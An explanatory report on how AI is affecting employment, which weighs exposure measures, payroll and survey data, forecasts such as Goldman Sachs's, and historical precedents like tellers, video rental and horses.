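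A job can score high on a measure of what AI can do but low on a measure of how much people use it. For example, AI might be able to draft most of a lawyer's letters while few lawyers let it. Measures of use also depend on the chatbot's customers, since a chatbot popular with programmers will make programming look especially exposed. On the version of Anthropic's measure that the New York Fed used, 40% of American workers have jobs with no exposure.

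For its own ratings, the Bureau ranked occupations on each measure, combined the ranks and sorted the occupations into four categories of exposure, from low to very high. Because a rank shows only how a job compares with others, some jobs would be rated very highly exposed even if AI could do little of anyone's work.

The theoretical measures also assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so they are badly out of date. All five measures treat a job's tasks as independent. They can't show when AI will take over the last task that keeps someone employed, or when customers will stop needing the service, as they did with video rental clerks.

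The choice of measure matters less for young workers than these differences suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five alternative measures. Each time, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 10 to 13% since November 2022.

### What the data can detect

Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in ADP's data in November 2022, and just over half of them worked in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers reduces total employment by less than 0.5%. A few months of normal growth would hide a loss of that size, so national totals would look healthy even if AI had caused all of it.

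Payroll data can reveal a change in such a small group, but ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. It also follows a fixed set of firms, so it would miss graduates who found work at new companies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In ADP's data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, with a margin of error running from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap may have been much smaller nationally than at ADP's clients.

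The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of that difference.

The government's count of the 18 occupations can also be slow to reflect changes in the mix of jobs. To get enough responses for small occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of survey data in each estimate. The estimates for May 2024 and May 2025 share four of their six rounds of responses. The Bureau updates each workplace's total employment, but information about its mix of occupations can be up to two and a half years old. If a company replaces half its clerks with software and hires engineers, the figures could take years to fully show the change.

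### Customer service agents

In May 2025, about 2.6 million people worked as customer service representatives in the United States. They earned an average of $46,590 a year, a third less than the average American employee. Much of their work is answering routine questions in writing or by phone, which chatbots can increasingly do.

The losses in this occupation are also among young workers. Employment of the youngest representatives fell by nearly 11% between November 2022 and July 2025, according to ADP Research. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 figures show that employment fell for representatives up to age 30 and grew for older ones.

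ADP's clients were still adding older customer service representatives while the national total fell by 4.8% in a year. This may be because the cuts were larger at firms outside the sample, such as call centres that closed. In February 2026, H&M announced 181 layoffs at a customer service centre in Chicago, as Broady and colleagues report. H&M did not say that AI was the reason.

A 4.8% annual fall is less than half the rate at which office workers normally leave their occupation, so employers as a group could have managed it without layoffs and would still have needed to hire some new agents. The jobs could also have gone abroad, since call centres were moving overseas long before conversational chatbots existed. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, which end in 2024, customer support workers who used chatbots had no significant change in earnings or hours.

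These figures count agents, not the calls and messages they answer. If chatbots now deal with the simple questions, the remaining agents may have fewer but harder conversations. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, their pay should then rise relative to other jobs. If a chatbot instead tells the agent what to say, more people could do the job and pay should fall. One year's average wage isn't enough to tell which is happening.

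### Translators

Translation is an obvious test of AI's effect because language models can now do much of the work. But Handel's figures, which showed the number of American translators growing quickly, end in 2018, and none of the studies above shows separately what has happened to translators since ChatGPT.

Many translators are freelancers, so the usual sources miss them. The Bureau's employer survey leaves out the self-employed, and ADP's records cover only people on a company's payroll. Data on layoffs and job advertisements don't show when a client sends a freelancer less work. Translation was not among the 11 occupations in the Danish study either.

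Even a complete count of translators could miss a large loss of income. Suppose a freelancer translates 40,000 words a month at 10 cents a word and earns $4,000. Her clients then start sending her machine translations to correct, at 5 cents a word. She handles as many words and still calls herself a translator, but she earns $2,000. To measure AI's effect on translators, researchers would need records of how much freelancers work and what clients pay them, as well as how many translators there are.

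## Do these precedents predict the effect of AI?

Economists who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment usually point out that total employment kept growing even as earlier machines eliminated millions of jobs. Their critics reply that AI can do a wider range of tasks than those machines, can learn more and improves faster.

### The case for precedent

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) reports that the columnist Ezra Klein found economists quite sceptical of mass joblessness. The public is more worried. In a March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

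Sceptics of AI job loss can point to many failed warnings. Ricardo, Marx and Keynes all wrote about permanent technological unemployment, but *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) reports that more jobs have appeared than disappeared over the past two centuries. The 1980s projections for clerical work also overstated its decline. Since 2022, unemployment has risen slightly less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85 points), according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

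New work is the usual explanation for this record. In *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), Goldman Sachs notes that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and infers that technology has created more than 85% of the jobs added since then. That estimate is too high because it counts every job in a new occupation as created by technology, including those that came from changes in taste or law.

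Two hundred years of history also provide few tests, because there have been only a few technological changes on this scale and they overlapped. Daron Acemoglu said in a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. He thinks creation ran ahead in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, especially for men without a college degree. He also relies on precedent, but from this weaker period, to estimate AI's effect. If AI did to office jobs what earlier automation did to factory jobs after 1980, he would expect limited net losses, below 2 to 4% of employment within five years.

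### How Frey and Osborne's estimates have fared

Frey and Osborne gave probably the best-known warning of recent decades in a 2017 study that put 47% of American jobs at high risk. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and classed anything above 70% as high risk.

Broady and colleagues compared these probabilities with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. They matched only 70 occupations because they started from the 40 most suited to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and the 40 least suited. The medians below come from the changes they list for each occupation.

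| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate (30 to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +0.5% |

The averages give every occupation equal weight, so a 131% rise in the number of people working as models counts as much as a 7% fall in the number of customer service representatives, a far larger group. Without models, the high-risk average would be −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average. The typical low-risk occupation hardly grew, and the low-risk average also depends on a few large gains, such as a 55% rise among prosthodontists, who make dentures and crowns.

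Frey and Osborne's scores therefore helped somewhat to identify the safer occupations, but did not help separate high-risk occupations from moderate-risk ones. Some occupations with scores above 80% did shrink sharply. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, 47% among switchboard operators and 33% among proofreaders. But it also fell by 42% among roofers' helpers, which computers do not obviously explain. The pandemic also disrupted many of these jobs.

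The scores are also out of date because AI can now do much of the work of writers and mathematicians. Frey and Osborne expected three kinds of work to be hard to automate: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and social interaction. They put the probability of automation at about 4% for writers and 5% for mathematicians. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of writers rose by 4% and the number of mathematicians fell by 16%. The number of translators, whose probability was 38%, fell by 9%.

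This evidence is a good reason not to read such scores as forecasts of job loss within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because the comparison ends in 2024 and the scores are based on an earlier generation of machines.

### A forecast built from a historical ratio

Goldman Sachs uses precedent more directly. Its economists expect AI to raise output per worker by about 15% once employers have fully adopted it, which they think will take about ten years. To estimate job displacement, they multiply this gain by the rate at which technology-driven productivity growth has usually displaced jobs.

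Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI would displace 6 to 7% of American jobs, with a range of 3 to 14% under other assumptions. Its *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) repeated the 6 to 7% estimate in March. By June, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs was forecasting 9%, or 15 million workers.

The bank still expected a 15% productivity gain, so its higher forecast did not come from expecting AI to be more productive. Either the ratio of job losses to productivity gains changed or the definition of displacement did. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* reports that the new method counts everyone whom automation pushes out of a job, not only the unemployed. It also reports that each 1% gain in productivity has tended to raise job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years. At that ratio, a 15% gain would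 raise job destruction by about 7.5 percentage points, not the 9 in the forecast.

| Share of jobs displaced | Ratio needed with a 15% productivity gain | Workers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7% | 0.40 to 0.47 | 10 to 12 million |
| 7.5% | 0.50 | 12.5 million |
| 9% | 0.60 | 15 million |

Small differences in the ratio therefore change the forecast by millions of people, and nobody knows the ratio for AI. The historical figure is an average over technologies with very different effects. The dial telephone eliminated most young operators' jobs in a city within a day, while cash machines spread for decades without reducing the number of tellers.

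The unemployment forecast depends on how quickly AI raises productivity. Goldman Sachs found that each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth typically raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, and that the effect disappeared after two years. A 15% gain over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which would raise unemployment by about 0.45 points, close to the half point the bank forecast in 2025. The same gain over five years would raise it by 0.9 points, and over three years by 1.5. These figures could be too low, since people take longer to find work when many others are looking.

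Briggs expects new jobs to absorb the displaced workers. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so he calculates that creating jobs 5% faster would be enough. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade. But if AI destroyed an extra 1.5 million jobs a year and job creation didn't speed up, the usual gain of one million jobs a year would become a loss of half a million.

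New kinds of work have also taken time to grow. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, reports that the bank counted more than 6 million workers in computer occupations that didn't exist 30 to 40 years ago, and another 8 to 9 million in jobs that depend on the gig economy, online shopping, content creation or video games. These 14 to 15 million jobs appeared over several decades. Under the forecast, a similar number of people would be looking for work within a single decade, though many could take jobs in older occupations if those are hiring.

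AI is currently reducing monthly job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs, according to Briggs. That is at most 180,000 jobs a year, about an eighth of the average annual pace he forecasts. If he is right, most of the displacement is still to come.

### AI reaches many occupations at once

Would-be telephone operators could become typists, and typists could become secretaries, but AI can do part of the work of secretaries, accounting clerks and customer service representatives at the same time.

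If AI affects this much work, the office technologies of the last fifty years may be the wrong comparison. Schneider and Vipond argue that the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only precedent of similar scale. They point out that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on recent decades could not have predicted the next century. They also see a similar purpose in the two technologies, since the machines of that period replaced muscle and dexterity and AI developers want to replace human thinking.

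The handloom weavers' experience is not reassuring. Autor and Thompson note that factories quickly wiped out the weavers' workshops after 1815, and that working-class living standards began to rise only after five decades of industrialisation. Over a longer period the economy created far more jobs than it lost, but many of the weavers died before that happened.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution assumes that AI will be as disruptive as its developers say, which Acemoglu doubts. About half of the work in the American economy involves physical tasks, which AI can't do without much better robots. He thinks the most vulnerable workers are the eight or nine million people in customer service and back offices, around 5% of the workforce.

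Neil Thompson, speaking on the same podcast, thinks AI's breadth makes it harder to rely on. A spreadsheet does a narrow range of tasks and never gets a multiplication wrong. AI will attempt almost any task but sometimes makes things up, so a company can't easily leave it unchecked. That makes AI easier to use as a tool for workers than as a replacement for them.

These are decent reasons to expect enough jobs overall, but not evidence of where a displaced claims clerk could find work. Goldman Sachs reports that construction work linked to data centres has grown by 216,000 jobs since 2022, and expects the power industry to need about 500,000 more workers by 2030. Other openings are in cleaning, fast food and home care. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at the bank, warns that people who lose office jobs may not suit this work. In earlier generations, displaced clerks often moved to other office jobs.

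### AI learns work that nobody can write down as rules

Most people can recognise a friend in a baby photograph, but nobody can list the steps involved. Autor and Thompson call this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". The paradox limited what older software could do, because a programmer had to specify every step in advance. Such software could add up a ledger, but it couldn't learn to judge whether a customer's explanation for a missing payment was believable.

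Modern AI learns from examples. Autor and Thompson compare a medical system that uses machine learning with an older program that diagnoses patients from ten measurements. The older program can learn how much weight to give each measurement, but it cannot discover that an eleventh matters. The machine learning system can find the eleventh in the data, even if no doctor has noticed it.

Accounting clerks and bank tellers kept their jobs partly by doing more work that needed judgement. If AI can learn that work too, employers may have less need to keep people for the rest of the job.

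Autor and Thompson accept this difference but reject two others that people often claim. Machines have always taken over things that only people could do, and chainsaws and calculators far surpass us at their tasks. Earlier machines also didn't always start with the least skilled workers, since weavers, cobblers and clockmakers had spent years learning their trades.

For AI, being able to learn a task is only the first step towards taking over a job. Thompson says a company must then give the AI all the information the worker had, which in a doctor's office includes private medical records. The system also has to cost less than the worker. Computers in the 1980s could in principle have done many routine tasks, but employers automated only a fraction of them.

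### Sixteen times better in thirteen months

A cash machine in 1985 did much the same things as one in 1975. AI agents are improving far faster. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

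A displaced worker can't plan around change this fast. Someone who began a two-year course in October 2025 to leave a job that AI could do has not yet finished it. Since then, AI has gone from failing nearly every project on the index to completing two in five. Telephone operators had much longer to adjust, because the dial took about six decades to spread through the Bell System.

The score doesn't mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. Each project comes with a brief and the necessary files, so the index leaves out much of the work of finding out what a client wants. And since AI still fails on most projects, someone has to check the results, though an employer who can do this cheaply might not need AI to succeed every time.

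Thompson expects AI adoption to take much longer than improvements in capability, with large companies automating first and some tasks never becoming worth automating. He compares AI to a rising tide instead of a crashing wave because workers can see it coming, but he concedes that seeing it coming doesn't protect them if it rises fast.

### More code, a little more software

Software development is the best place to check whether fast AI speeds up a whole business, because programmers adopted AI early and record nearly everything they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

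The table shows developers' output after they adopted three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a version ready for users.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
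| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues think the later stages slow the process, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Suppose the code and the human review matter equally at one stage, the amount of review stays fixed, and x is the amount of code relative to before. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

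(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, so further gains in output require faster review.

Bottlenecks like this help explain why AI can transform a task but not the whole company. But they protect jobs less than people often assume. If each developer can release 30% more software and customers want no more than before, a company needs only about 77% as many developers (1 ÷ 1.3).

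Whether jobs survive then depends on demand, as it did for weavers. Demirer and colleagues looked for growing demand in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need time to find them.

On this evidence, demand for consumer apps has not been elastic enough to absorb the extra output. The study doesn't cover software that companies buy or write for their own use, where demand could be much stronger. According to the study, the figures also may not apply outside software, where AI use is most advanced so far.

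The bottleneck may not last. The newest agents in the study already prepared entire pull requests, and later ones may do more of the review. Autor and Thompson give the example of chess, in which teams of a human and a computer briefly beat either alone, until computers improved so much that the human added nothing.

### Comparative advantage and pay

Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. The argument is based on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least.

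Suppose an AI system can check 100 invoices or settle 20 complaints in an hour, while a clerk can check five invoices or settle four complaints. The system is faster at both. But settling one complaint takes the system as long as checking five invoices, while it takes the clerk only as long as checking 1.25. If the system has no hours to spare, the office gets more done when the clerk handles complaints and the system checks invoices.

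Scarce computing can leave work for a clerk who handles complaints, but it doesn't guarantee her a decent wage. Suppose she handles four complaints an hour and an AI system could do the same work in 12 minutes. If computing costs $200 an hour, an employer could pay her up to $40 an hour before the AI became cheaper. If computing costs $1 an hour, that limit falls to 20 cents. AI might make many of the things she buys cheaper, but probably not the land under her home. Well-paid work therefore requires computing to stay scarce and expensive relative to what it can do, and the history of typists and tellers can't show whether it will.

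Oks uses comparative advantage in a looser sense to argue that mass job loss is not imminent. In a passage Daigle quotes in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, Oks says the question is whether a person working with AI can produce more than AI alone. He thinks the answer will often be yes, because companies have designed their procedures around people, with many delays and exceptions that need a person. He expects the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects to close faster than it did for electricity or steam, but not immediately.

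His account of bank tellers shows how this protection could end, because customers could bank by phone without using a branch. Similarly, a new insurance company that designed its claims process for AI from the start would have few of the old procedures or the jobs that depend on them.

Schickling, an economist at the investment company Vanguard, thinks AI is still closer to the cash machine than to mobile banking. He notes that the share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, and expects AI to cause serious disruption only when companies reorganise around it. This is a sensible reading of the teller case, but it doesn't predict when companies will reorganise. Tellers had about forty years between the first cash machine and the smartphone. The change could come faster with AI, because AI companies are already selling agents that can run whole processes.

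### People and horses

According to Edwards, Wassily Leontief claimed in 1983 that humans' role as the most important factor of production would diminish and then disappear, as the role of horses had. People now shorten this comparison to "humans could go the way of horses".

The example of horses is a warning that a technology can be in use for decades before it displaces labor. The number of horses in the United States peaked only around 1920, some ninety years after the first American railways. For most of that time, anyone who counted horses could have concluded that engines were good for them. Horses then lost their place, even though they still had some comparative advantage, because the work they could still do was worth less than their feed and stabling.

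The usual answer to the comparison with horses is that people keep finding new things to do. Horses provided mainly muscle, while a former typist could learn to book travel or manage an office. This argument is strong for every earlier technology, but weaker for one that can also learn the new work, perhaps sooner than the typist can.

Goldman Sachs considered the horse comparison in January 2026 and remained sceptical of permanent unemployment. But AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the bank's report as saying this depends on people keeping an advantage in some parts of production. Horses did not keep one, and it is disputed whether people will.

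Unlike horses, people also have political rights and can own property. They can vote for wage insurance or buy shares in the companies whose technology replaces them. This might not preserve anyone's job, but it could determine whether people without jobs have an income.

### Two futures for human expertise

In one of the two scenarios Autor and Thompson describe, AI takes over many existing tasks, but new kinds of work appear that we can't yet imagine. They point out that the ancient Greeks could have automated everything they did and still not have had aircraft, telephones or penicillin, or the jobs that came with them. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that the world has a fixed amount of expertise for people to master.

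Even in this scenario, the new work may come too late for the people who lost their jobs, or go to others. Factory workers who lost jobs to machines rarely became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists would become AI researchers. The six clerical and service occupations are most useful for showing who gets left behind during a transition.

In the other scenario, AI does everything better and more cheaply than people, so human labour loses its scarcity value. Beachfront houses and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell to pay for them. Workers now receive about 60% of the value that rich economies produce. Autor and Thompson worry about how people would find purpose without work, who would receive the income, and whether democracy would survive if most voters seemed to contribute nothing. They think a crisis could begin much earlier,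 if labour's share of income fell sharply while most people still had jobs.

No case in the history of office work resembles that second future, so precedent can't confirm it or rule it out. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less sure about 2040 and 2050, so they favour policies that would help in either scenario, such as giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. People would then receive some of the income from any machines that replaced them.

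### What a slow start can predict

AI's early effects on employment have been small, but they could still grow, as job losses in video rental did. Video rental jobs fell by 4% in 2005 and by 39% in 2011. If the decline had continued at 4% a year, about 78% of the 2005 jobs would have remained six years later, but only 27% did.

But a 4% fall doesn't always lead to a collapse. Teller jobs declined by an average of 3.8% a year between 2014 and 2025. If they had fallen the way video rental jobs did, about 140,000 would have been left by 2020, but there were still 339,200 in 2025.

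Customer service is now at a similar point. The United States had about 2.6 million customer service representatives in May 2025, 4.8% fewer than a year earlier. The next table shows how many there would be six years later on three paths.

| Path after May 2025 | Representatives in May 2031 |
|---|---|
| Same as tellers after 2014 (−3.8% a year) | 2.1 million |
| Continues at −4.8% a year | 1.9 million |
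| Same as video rental after 2005 | 0.7 million |

A fall of 4 or 5% fits the start of all three, so it can't help us choose between them. Someone who already thought there was a one-in-ten chance of collapse rather than slow decline has no reason to change that estimate after seeing the figure.

Demand might give an earlier warning of job losses than employment figures. Video rental's output fell by 13% in 2005, about three times as fast as its jobs. This signal is unreliable, though, because teller transactions per bank office fell by 45% between 1992 and 2013 without a collapse in teller jobs. For customer service, the equivalent figure would be the number of calls and messages that human staff still answer.
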